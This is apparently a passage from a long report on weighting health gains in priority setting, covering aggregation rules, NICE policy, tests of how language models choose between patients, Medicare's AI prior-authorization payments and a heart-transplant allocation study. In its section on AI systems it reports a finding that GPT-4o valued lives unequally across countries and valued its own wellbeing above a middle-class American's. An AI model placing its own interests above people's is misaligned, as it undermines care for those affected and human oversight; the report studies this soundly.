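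Negotiation is another option. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* (Baker, Mason and colleagues, 2021) draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. Someone who thinks cost should never decide who gets treated and someone who cares about a dignified death could both support an exception for treatments that relieve dying patients. The 52 percent who favoured such an exception in the 2014 survey probably included people with each view. Baker and colleagues propose studying people's principles, the policies they support and the patients they would treat, to find where they agree.

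A compromise reached by a small group might still be unacceptable to everyone else. *Preferences as fairness judgments* therefore suggests that interested parties first negotiate a draft framework and that researchers then survey the population to test whether it can win general consent. The negotiation depends heavily on who takes part. Drug companies and patient groups can send someone to argue for them, but the patients who will lose care to pay for a new drug cannot, because they don't know they will be the ones affected.

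| Rule | How strength of feeling counts | Effect of an extreme answer | Influence of a minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | By the size of the number a person gives | Large, unless the survey limits it | Can be large if its answers are high |
| Median | Not at all | Same as any answer on that side of the middle | Small |
| Majority vote | Not at all | Same as any other vote | None if it loses, however narrowly |
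| Negotiated compromise | Through argument and concessions | Others can question the reasons for it | Depends on who takes part and what they can block |

### What no rule can do

Voting becomes less reliable when people must choose between kinds of policy rather than sizes of a number. Suppose an agency could use equal weights, a premium for longer life near death or a premium for palliative care, and three equally large groups rank these options as follows:

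| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal weights | Palliative care | Longer life |
| 2 | Longer life | Equal weights | Palliative care |
| 3 | Palliative care | Longer life | Equal weights |

Two out of three groups prefer equal weights to a palliative care premium, and two out of three prefer a palliative care premium to a premium for longer life. But two out of three also prefer a premium for longer life to equal weights. Whatever the agency chooses, a majority would prefer another option, even though each group's ranking is consistent.

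The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. If there are at least three options, no method that uses only people's rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- It ranks one option above another if everybody does.
- Its ranking of two options does not depend on what people think of a third.
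- It does not simply follow one person's preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two responses to Arrow's theorem. The political scientist William Riker thought it showed that populist democracy was impossible. Amartya Sen, among others, thought it showed that rankings alone contain too little information for good social choices. Person trade-offs supply some of the missing information because they record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Taking the mean can therefore avoid Arrow's result, but only by assuming that one person's 10 means the same as another's.

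Requiring a larger majority for change can also help. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that under certain conditions no alternative can win 64 percent of the vote against the policy the mean voter likes best. This is true even when policies differ in several ways at once, where the median result for simple majorities no longer holds. The five people in the earlier example don't meet the conditions, since 80 percent of them prefer 1.5 to the mean. Answers as lopsided as those in OHE's survey may not meet them either.

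### Keeping more than one weight

An agency does not have to use one weight to represent everybody. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* argues that when several values matter, they do not always determine one best way to share resources. If that is right, the agency could keep several defensible weights and report which decisions depend on which weight it uses.

For patients with a 75 percent shortfall and a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, the highest acceptable price is £35,000 with a weight of 1, £61,250 with OHE's median and £89,600 with its mean. A committee could accept a treatment at £30,000 and reject one at £100,000 without choosing among these weights. At £50,000, it would have to decide whether to give these patients any extra weight. At £75,000, only the mean would justify approval, so the decision would depend on the minority who gave very high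 answers.

This approach has two drawbacks. If companies know that an agency might accept the highest of three weights, they have a reason to price their drugs accordingly. A committee free to pick a weight for each drug could also treat similar patients differently. The agency would still need a default weight for disputed cases, and it should choose the rule for calculating that weight before seeing the survey results, so that nobody can pick the average that gives the answer they want. The qualitative part of NICE's own large survey could help the agency tell a considered answer of 10 from a protest.

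## Whose preferences should count: patients, the public, taxpayers or officials?

Patients have the best claim to say what an illness is like, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much care other people should lose to treat it. The public has a better claim to decide that, because everyone helps pay for the health service and may need it. But an agency shouldn't simply adopt whatever most people prefer, since some preferences come from prejudice or ignorance.

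### Patients know the illness

An agency has to measure a health gain before weighting it, and the measurement depends on whose values the agency uses to score quality of life. England and the Netherlands use the public's values, while Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency has preferred patients', according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*.

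The case for asking patients is that healthy people often misjudge what illness is like. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* explains that people who imagine a disability focus on the change from their present health and overlook how they would adapt. They may picture losing the ability to walk, but not an ordinary day five years later, when they have new skills and interests.

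Patients can also misjudge their own health. Someone who has been ill for decades may have forgotten what full health is like, or may have learned to expect little. If an agency takes that person's contentment at face value, it will value a cure less, which penalises the patients who worked hardest to adapt. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 articles and found that each side accuses the other's preferred group of much the same errors. It concluded that patients are probably the more accurate source overall, because they are better informed.

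The size of the disagreement depends on which question people are asked. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) pooled 30 studies in which patients and other people, mostly members of the public, scored health states. Patients' scores were 0.05 higher on average with the time trade-off, which asks how much life a person would give up to be in full health. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly with the standard gamble, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for a cure.

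The gap in the time trade-off was 0.02 when both groups scored a written description, but 0.24 when patients scored their own health. The larger figure is uncertain because only three of the 25 estimates used patients' scores of their own health. An earlier review by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no significant gap, but Peeters points out that it covered only 11 studies and sometimes counted the same respondents more than once.

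Even a modest gap can affect which treatments an agency funds. Suppose the public scores an illness at 0.5, and two treatments cost £10,000 each. One restores a patient to full health for a year, and the other gives a patient one more year of life with the illness:

| Who scores the illness | Score | Cost per QALY of a year in full health | Cost per QALY of an extra year with the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
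| The public | 0.50 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Patients, if they score it 0.05 higher | 0.55 | £22,200 | £18,200 |
| Patients, if they score it 0.24 higher | 0.74 | £38,500 | £13,500 |

Using patients' values makes treatments that extend life look more cost-effective and treatments that relieve illness look less so. With the largest gap, the year in full health would cost more than the top of NICE's range. An agency that switched to patients' values out of respect for patients could therefore end up refusing to fund treatments that relieve their illness.

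Patients and the public may also disagree about which problems matter most. *Relative importance of the EQ-5D five dimensions among patients with chronic diseases*, a study in South Korea, found that using the public's values could give somewhat lower priority to treating severe pain, anxiety and depression.

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* recommends separating whose values researchers want from what they ask people to value, and doing so removes part of this dispute. Patients are members of the public too, and a large enough survey will include people with many illnesses. If researchers ask every respondent to score their own current health, they get values based on experience without surveying each patient group separately.

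Even with better scores, we wouldn't know how much extra weight a patient's gain deserves. Giving a disease a higher weight benefits people who have it, but most of the loss falls on people with other diseases. They are patients too, so a rule that patients should decide leaves open which patients. Helgesson and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing what a health state is like from having a right to influence policy.

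### The public pays and may fall ill

The usual argument for asking the public is that a health service is a form of insurance, so people should choose what it covers before they know which illness they will have, when they have no special interest in any one disease. But many people already know some of their risks. People with a rare inherited disease know which treatment they will need, and most others know they will never need it, so a majority could leave the disease out of the insurance at no risk to themselves.

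Another common argument is that taxpayers should decide how the health service spends their money. Taken literally, this would give the most say to people who pay the most tax, and perhaps none to children or people too ill to work, which few people would accept. If every citizen should have an equal say regardless of how much tax they pay, their right to a say can't come from paying tax.

Taxpayers have a stronger claim to decide how large the health budget should be. Once the government has fixed the budget, a higher weight takes resources from other patients, not from taxpayers.

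The main objection to relying on the public is that many people misjudge life with a disease. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, piloted a test of this. They asked 62 members of the public how illness would affect things like a person's activities, independence and relationships, and compared the answers with patients' experience. An agency could use such a test to find out which illnesses it needs to explain better before asking people to set priorities.

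### Officials are informed, but have values of their own

Officials know the budget, hear the evidence and have to answer for their decisions, but they may substitute their own values for everyone else's. When NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002, it acknowledged that it and its committees had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the values of the people the NHS serves.

The few studies that compare the public with decision-makers suggest that their values are similar. *Societal preferences for distributive justice in the allocation of healthcare resources* (Skedgel, Wailoo and Akehurst, 2015) surveyed 612 members of the public and 44 health system decision-makers and cancer professionals in Canada. Respondents imagined managing a fixed budget and chose 11 times between two cancer programmes that cost the same. The programmes differed in the patients' age, life expectancy and quality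 of life, how much they would gain, and how many would be treated.

On average, the public chose the programme that produced more QALYs 6.8 times out of 11 and the professionals 6.5 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 3 percent of the public and 2 percent of the professionals chose it every time. Respondents overall gave lower priority to patients with the shortest life expectancy, and the two groups did not differ significantly on this or any other feature.

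The professionals did not choose more carefully than the public, either. In one question, 96 percent of the public chose the programme that was better in every way that mattered, compared with 84 percent of the professionals.

The study included only 44 professionals, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. About half of them worked in oncology, and some may never have set priorities for a whole health system. Asking the public to imagine being a decision-maker may also have made the groups' answers more alike.

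*Eliciting societal preferences of reimbursement decision criteria for anti cancer drugs* (Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared 300 members of the South Korean public with 30 healthcare professionals. Both groups thought clinical benefit should matter most in decisions about reimbursing cancer drugs, followed by cost-effectiveness and severity, and both put innovation last. They disagreed about how much weight to give the number of patients and the lack of other treatments. The professionals weren't necessarily officials, so the study is only indirect evidence about the people who run health systems.

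If officials do share most of the public's values, a greater danger may be that they give in to pressure from ministers or drug companies. A survey can't detect this, because officials aren't under that pressure when they fill it in.

### Should public preferences settle the matter?

The democratic argument is that people should have a say in the rules for who gets care, especially when experts can't prove that one weight is correct. Public involvement may also make hard decisions easier to accept. *The Relevance of Personal Characteristics in Allocating Health Care Resources* contrasts Germany, where priorities mostly reflect doctors' preferences, with countries such as Sweden, Israel and Britain, where the public helped write guidelines and the resulting decisions were better accepted.

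Suppose a majority wanted to give health gains for disabled people half the normal weight. A good survey would measure how many people held this view, but not whether it was fair. Respondents might hold it because they underestimate how good life with a disability can be, or because they think disabled people matter less. Better information could correct the underestimate but may not change the belief that disabled people matter less.

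Discussion is one way to filter out such preferences. It weakened support for giving smokers and heavy drinkers lower priority in the small English study described earlier, and in NICE's 2025 dialogue it corrected some people's belief that sickle cell disease is mild. But the result depends on who takes part, and a group can keep its prejudices even after a long discussion.

Researchers can also use an ethical test to choose what a survey asks about. Skedgel and colleagues identified 14 characteristics that might affect priority, and kept those supported by both the public and a defensible theory of justice. They left out whether patients were responsible for their illness, because they found public support for considering it but little ethical justification. They left out patients' social role for the opposite reason.

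Age passed the ethical test, and respondents then favoured younger patients. Swedish law would have excluded age. Skedgel and colleagues admit that their judgements were subjective, and another team could reasonably have made a different list. An ethical test therefore gives some of the public's influence to whoever applies it. Publishing the survey results with and without the excluded preferences would at least show what difference the test made.

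Fixed rules against discrimination protect minorities more reliably, because they apply whatever a survey finds. A legislature can pass them openly, before anyone knows which patients will gain or lose. But they can also block preferences that many people would defend, such as giving a 20-year-old priority over an 80-year-old. They make the most sense for characteristics like race or social position, where a majority's preference would be a poor reason to give anyone less care.

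### Accountability for reasonableness

Even after filtering, people will disagree about the right weight. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin therefore asked what would make a decision legitimate to people who still disagree with it. They called their answer "accountability for reasonableness". *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* traces it to work on American health maintenance organisations, which combine insurance with medical care, and to theories of justice that emphasise democratic discussion. It has four conditions:

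- Publicity: the agency publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would agree that those reasons are relevant.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the agency can change it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the agency meets the other three conditions.

If NICE rejects a drug because the money would do more good for other patients, a patient who needs the drug may disagree with the decision but still accept that the reason is relevant. That patient could not be expected to accept a minister's grievance against the manufacturer as a relevant reason.

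These conditions rule out bad reasons but don't determine a specific weight. Fair-minded people could defend 1.2 or 3. Charlton and DiStefano (2024) argue in *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* that NICE cannot fully justify its decisions by claiming to have followed a fair procedure. They propose also checking whether its policies are consistent with one another.

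NICE says it follows accountability for reasonableness. Victoria Charlton tested that claim in *NICE and Fair?* by analysing 32 policy documents and interviewing eight people who had worked with NICE or followed it closely. Charlton found that detailed rules had increasingly replaced the committees' own judgement. The main guidance grew from eight pages in 1999 to 139 pages in two manuals.

Rules can make decisions fairer by treating similar patients alike, but they can also hide value judgements. NICE's decision to ignore a treatment's effect on economic productivity, for example, appears 45 pages into a technical manual, where few members of the public would look for an ethical choice.

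The end-of-life rule did badly on publicity and relevance, and NICE never justified its criteria. Several interviewees thought the £50,000 limit came from a political need to approve a particular cancer drug. If they were right, NICE had left the real reason out of its public account. Charlton also notes that surveys and the Citizens Council's discussions gave reason to doubt that fair-minded people would support the values behind the rule.

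A change in 2016 made the rule even more generous. A drug now needed only "the prospect of" adding three months of life, although trials of cancer drugs often leave it very uncertain how well the drugs work. Charlton argues that this nearly reversed the burden of proof, since a committee that wanted to reject a drug had to show that it probably wouldn't meet the criteria.

Charlton's study examined policies, not individual decisions, and it can't show how many patients lost care as a result. Charlton acknowledges that leaving more to a committee's judgement might make its reasons even harder to publish. For example, NICE treated "innovation" as a reason to fund drugs but left the term largely undefined, and *Innovation as a value in healthcare priority-setting* found that committees interpreted it in very different ways.

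NICE replaced its 2008 statement of social values with a new set of principles in 2020. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK’s National Institute*, found that much of the text came from the old document, and that NICE didn't fully explain how or why its approach had changed since 2008.

### Guessing at the public's values

When NICE said in 2009 that the public valued extra time near death, its most visible evidence was the anger over refused cancer drugs. Morrell, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *What Aspects of Illness Influence Public Preferences for Healthcare Priority Setting?*, suggest why public anger may be a poor guide to public preferences. They asked 905 people in the UK to make 15 choices between conditions for the NHS to treat. Respondents generally preferred to treat curable conditions over ones that would kill within two years,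 but they strongly favoured conditions with no existing treatment. The results imply that they would give up about five QALYs per patient to treat one of these instead of a condition that already had a choice of treatments.

The kidney cancer patients who protested in 2008 were dying and had few other treatment options. People who sympathised with them may have cared more about the lack of options. If so, NICE's rule gave extra weight to the wrong feature. Morrell's survey doesn't prove this, since it took place nine years later and a minority of its respondents did favour patients in worse health. The protest couldn't show which feature mattered more to people, but a survey in 2008 could have tested each one separately.

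Appealing to unmeasured public values also makes a policy harder to challenge. Voters can hold ministers responsible if they say they want to spend more on cancer drugs. But when an agency says it is only following the public's wishes, patients who lose care have nobody to blame and no figures to dispute.

NICE could have responded to the protests without waiting years for research. It could have introduced the premium as a temporary measure, admitted that it was guessing at the public's values, and set a date by which it would measure them and reconsider. It came closer to this with the severity modifier, which it proposed in 2021 alongside a call for more research.

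## What weights do current AI systems apply when lives or costs are at stake?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show consistent leanings when researchers make them choose between patients. But these leanings vary between models, and some disappear when the format of the question changes. The main tests don't measure how much a model would spend to gain one quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The weights are easier to find in some systems already in use, because they come from a time horizon or a payment rule.

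### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, choices between two patients for one kidney. Earlier researchers had put the same choices to people. In a set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and each model went through the set 60 times.

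When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models agreed with people less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, favoured patients with fewer dependents. The models' answers also varied much less. About 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of the models' answers.

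A second experiment tested how the features combine, using eight patient profiles that varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). It compared the models' choices between every pair of profiles with those of 289 people. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but they made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. The two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient whatever else differed, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Rules like these give one feature unlimited weight, so there is no exchange rate between it and the others.

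The models came closest to people when one patient was better placed in every respect, a choice on which over 90 percent of people usually agreed. When people were more divided, most models often chose the patient that the majority did not. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity.

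Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". A hospital that asked one of these models for advice would get a firm answer in cases where many people would hesitate.

### Should blame affect who gets treated?

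In a later study by three of the same researchers, most models did leave the choice between two patients to chance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for 19 configurations in all. In the scenario, both patients needed the same kidney. Only one had damaged their health by drinking heavily, taking drugs or smoking, and that patient had since stopped.

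| Who decided | Gave the kidney to the patient with no harmful habit |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4% |

Most of the remaining answers were to choose at random. In a related scenario, the models held the patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did (4.43 versus 4.42 out of 5). But they rated the statement that deciding on this basis would be unfair at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

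Most people gave the patient with the harmful habit a weight below 1, while most models weighted both patients equally. This difference doesn't make the models wrong. Discussion weakened this kind of preference in the small English study described earlier, so a developer who trained a model to match people's first answers might be training it on a view that some people would give up after discussion.

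Hosseini and colleagues repeated the question with the words "flip a coin" and got the same result, so wording doesn't explain why the earlier models almost never left the choice to chance. They point instead to the patients, who were identical in this study except for a habit that the models disregarded. Most of the models were also newer, which may explain part of the difference.

Some results differed from the averages. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with no harmful habit and never chose at random. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku chose at random every time for kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but in 85 percent of hip replacement cases it favoured the patient who had never smoked. In the hip scenario, smoking made recovery from surgery harder but had not caused the disease, so the model's choices may have reflected expected benefit rather than blame.

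### Inferring weights from medical dilemmas

Researchers at Harvard and other institutions tried to estimate weights for broader ethical principles in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 50 dilemmas in which a doctor could reasonably recommend either of two actions, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. They put the dilemmas to 25 American physicians and 12 models, and asked each model ten times.

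Each action could promote, violate or leave alone four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The researchers scored these as +1, −1 and 0, and subtracted one action's scores from the other's to get a difference, d, for each value. They then found the weights that best fitted the choices:

log-odds of choosing action 1 = (w₁ × d₁) + (w₂ × d₂) + (w₃ × d₃) + (w₄ × d₄)

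Researchers use the same kind of calculation in discrete choice experiments. Chandak and colleagues converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent and found that eight of the 12 models fell within the range around the physicians' combined profile that contained 95 percent of individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy 6 to 13 percent of the total, compared with 44 percent for the physicians.

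The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on how people score the actions. When other physicians rescored the cases, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the order of all four values stayed the same for only two. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less.

A firmer result is that each model rarely changes its answer. For 11 of the 12 models, all ten answers matched in the typical case. Physicians often disagreed with each other, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither action was supported by more than 70 percent of them. A patient who sees two doctors may hear two opinions, but if every clinic in a region used the same model, patients could get the same side of a contested question each time.

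Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, used a similar approach with 208 cases and 11 models. When one of the two actions promoted justice, the models chose it in 57 to 70 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any other value. They mostly favoured equality over giving priority to the greatest need. But the researchers define equality in terms of whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. That is close to opportunity cost, so the models may have been refusing to pay very high prices rather than insisting on equal shares.

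Zhao and colleagues also report that models favoured justice when a committee was deciding and autonomy when an individual was. This could matter a lot to a health agency, which decides by committee. However, the researchers did not test the same case with only the decision-maker changed. Nearly all the cases about justice involved a committee, so the subject of the case, rather than who decided, could explain much of the pattern.

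### How many lives in one country equal one in another?

The most widely discussed figures come from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Its researchers repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve for the value, U, that the model's choices implied for saving N lives:

U = a × ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" estimated how many lives in one country AI models valued as much as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The same method, applied to wellbeing measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

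These ratios can exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same a and differ only by 0.5 in b. The exchange rate is then e raised to the power 0.5 ÷ a. If a is 1, about 1.6 lives in one country equal one in the other. If a is 0.25, meaning that extra lives hardly affect the model's choices, the figure is 7.4. The end-of-life label in Rowen's survey looked so valuable for the same reason.

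In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the more basic objection that the original test did not let the model answer that the lives were equal. They asked GPT-4o about every pairing of 11 countries in two formats. When each of the four possible answers favoured one country or the other, some countries again came out ahead. When a fifth answer, "No preference", was available, GPT-4o chose it every time.

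This result shows that GPT-4o did not rank the countries when it could avoid doing so, but the forced answers still matter. A system that has to put patients in order cannot call every pair a tie, and if it always breaks ties the same way, one group will lose repeatedly. A designer could prevent that by breaking ties at random.

Many models choose a neutral option when offered one. *Mind the Gap: How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models* (2026) tested 24 models and found that between 48 and 100 percent of answers about general preferences were "equal" or "depends". Medical advice may be different, since models still recommended one of the two actions about 99 percent of the time when Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose.

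Other changes in wording have mixed effects, as they do for people. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed two to six of each model's answers, although the two Claude models it compared kept their relative order. Chandak and colleagues found that rewording a case changed fewer than 9 percent of decisions, while reversing the values at stake changed 23 percent. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), answers to a values questionnaire varied by 9.3 percent across five versions of the instructions, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by 2.5 percent. Concrete cases therefore seem to give steadier results than general questions.

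The monetary values that models give also depend on context. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports how much money models would accept for inconveniences such as an hour's wait. For most models the amount rose when the wait was for a medical appointment, while Llama gave the same figure for every kind of appointment. These tradeoffs don't involve lives, so it would be a mistake to calculate a cost per QALY from them.

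### From test answers to real decisions

A test of this kind can show that a model favours younger patients, or that it gives less weight to autonomy than another model does. It can also show a hospital that a model will give the same answer every time. These are good reasons to test a model before using it.

These tests differ greatly from real decisions. Kidney allocation depends on medical matching, logistics and law, which the scenarios leave out. Doctors can question or ignore a model's advice, and a hospital can give the model its own rules. The tests also go out of date quickly. The exchange rates came from GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and companies have since released many newer models.

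A health agency would also need the test described earlier, which finds the price per QALY at which a system switches from approval to refusal for different groups of patients. None of these studies ran that test, but its results would let the agency compare the model's value weights with NICE's 1.7.

### Weights that nobody chose as weights

A time horizon can act as a value weight. When the UK began offering donated livers by a national score in 2018, the score compared how long patients would probably live with and without a transplant, but only over the next five years. Critics objected that this put younger patients at a disadvantage. Two invented patients show why, treating their lifespans as certain for simplicity:

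| Patient | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4 | 30 | 26 years | 1 year |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 10 | 9 years | 4 years |

The older patient gets priority, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years. Each year the older patient gains counts about 12 times as much as each year the younger patient gains. A short horizon has a practical advantage, because doctors can predict outcomes over five years better than over thirty. But a designer who chose it for that reason would also be setting a policy on age, one that conflicts with the priority for younger patients found in many surveys.

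Training data can also set weights, as in the earlier insurer example. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 kidney decisions made by 132 people. After training, one model correctly predicted 77 percent of further decisions by the same people, up from 58 percent, and the models favoured lighter drinkers and patients with dependents more often. They would have learned any prejudice in those decisions the same way. A decision tree, a much simpler model whose rules a person can read, predicted 78 percent correctly.

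A payment rule can also act as a weight, and may do so in a Medicare programme called WISeR. Since January 2026, patients in six American states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private companies use AI to help review the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, estimates that about a quarter of health spending is wasteful, and plans to run the programme until the end of 2031.

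Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. The payment is a share of Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. Suppose the payment is $1,000 and there is a 40 percent chance that a resubmission or appeal will overturn the refusal and cancel the payment. Refusing then earns $600 on average, while approving earns nothing. A company interested only in money would refuse unless it expected penalties and extra work to cost more than $600.

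The patient's health affects this calculation only through the penalties for mistakes. The payment is also larger for more expensive services, although the coverage rules have not changed. Medicare may not use a cost-per-QALY threshold, but the programme gives reviewers a financial reason to look harder at expensive care.

CMS has tried to limit this incentive. A clinician must review every refusal, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and a company receives only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments or remove a company for poor performance. How well this works depends on how often audits catch wrong refusals and how many patients give up before they appeal.

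The early evidence is worrying. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusals. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, based on about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. Officials respond that advance approval reduces fraud and contains costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). In July, the Senate voted along party lines to keep the programme.

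These reports don't establish that the payment rule caused the refusals. A company on a flat fee could also have had backlogs and made mistakes in its first months. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, criticises the programme but accepts that traditional Medicare, which pays doctors for each service, can also distort their decisions by encouraging them to order unnecessary care. CMS could test whether the payment rule matters by paying some companies a flat fee and comparing how often they and the other companies wrongly refuse care.

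## How can public values be built into an AI system's objective?

Designers can ask people to compare the results a system might produce, calculate the weights their answers imply, and have a computer search for the policy that scores highest under those weights. Researchers did this for heart transplants in 2026, and in simulation their policy scored far better than current US policy. But the weights came from only 26 people, all in academic communities. Optimisation methods also can't determine whose values the objective should contain.

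### Comparing results for a whole system

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two sets of results for the whole country, each described by six outcomes, rather than choose which patient should get a heart. In one question, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A and gained slightly more years of life from each heart, but 55 fewer people from disadvantaged areas received transplants. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

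The researchers assumed that each person values results by a linear formula:

value = (w₁ × life years gained) + (w₂ × survival while waiting) + … + (w₆ × short travel distance)

Each outcome is scaled from 0 to 1 over a fixed range, and the six weights add up to 1. On this scale, option B is 0.28 better for survival and 0.09 worse for disadvantaged patients. If nothing else differed, a participant who chose A would have to give disadvantaged patients at least three times as much weight as survival, so the program could discard every set of weights that doesn't. It then presents another question to narrow the remaining sets. If 30 questions don't narrow them enough, a second stage compares the remaining candidates until one is left. Participants answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40.

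The researchers then took the mean of everyone's weights:

| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Improvement worth one more life year per heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 3.9 points |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 10.9 points |
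| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 14.5 points |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13.1 points |
| Distance each heart travels | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 | 544 miles |

Zilberstein and colleagues conclude that transplants for disadvantaged patients were among the lowest priorities. But the size of a weight depends on the range of the outcome and on how many people each percentage point covers. With the patient numbers in the example question, one more year per heart is about 3,500 life years, an extra 3.9 points of survival is about 195 deaths prevented, and an extra 14.5 points for disadvantaged areas is about 145 transplants. These gains have equal value under the same weights, so preventing one death is worth about 18 life years, and one more transplant for someone from a disadvantaged area is worth about 24. Participants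 may not have intended this. They may have reacted to the percentages rather than to the number of people, although the screen displayed both.

### What the scores of 0.66 and 0.95 mean

To find a policy that fits the weights, a program first worked out the best possible allocation of hearts for January to March 2019, knowing in advance which donors and patients would appear. A neural network then learned to imitate those choices without the foreknowledge. The researchers tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019, against the current rules and a "greedy" policy that always picks the patient with the most life years to gain:

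| | Current policy | Greedy policy | New policy | Best possible with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
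| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Value by the participants' weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible value | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The score depends on where each scale starts, so the current policy's 0.66 does not mean that it achieves two-thirds of what the public wants. If the researchers had counted life years from zero instead of five, at the same value per year, the current policy would have scored 0.73. The new policy achieves 84 percent of the possible improvement over the current one, which is a more robust figure.

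About nine-tenths of that improvement comes from life years. The greedy policy, which ignores the other five outcomes, scores 0.92. Using the survey's weights raised the score to 0.95, mostly by giving more hearts to people from disadvantaged areas and people who are hard to match. Survival without a transplant hardly varies between policies, so its weight of 0.28 had almost no effect. The survey had asked about survival rates from 50 to 100 percent because the options did not have to be achievable.

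The scores also can't show that the public shares these values. Of the 26 participants, 14 had doctorates, 15 lived in the American Northeast, and the published breakdown lists no Black participants. Another 22 people quit after an average of eight questions and the researchers excluded them, so the weights may leave out the views of people who found the choices harder or more objectionable.

The choice of participants matters more for deciding between the new policy and the greedy one, or how much more priority to give disadvantaged patients, than for comparing the new policy with the current one. The new policy does better than the current one on every outcome except distance, so people with very different values would mostly prefer it, provided that the predictions of life years are right.

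### Asking about individual patients

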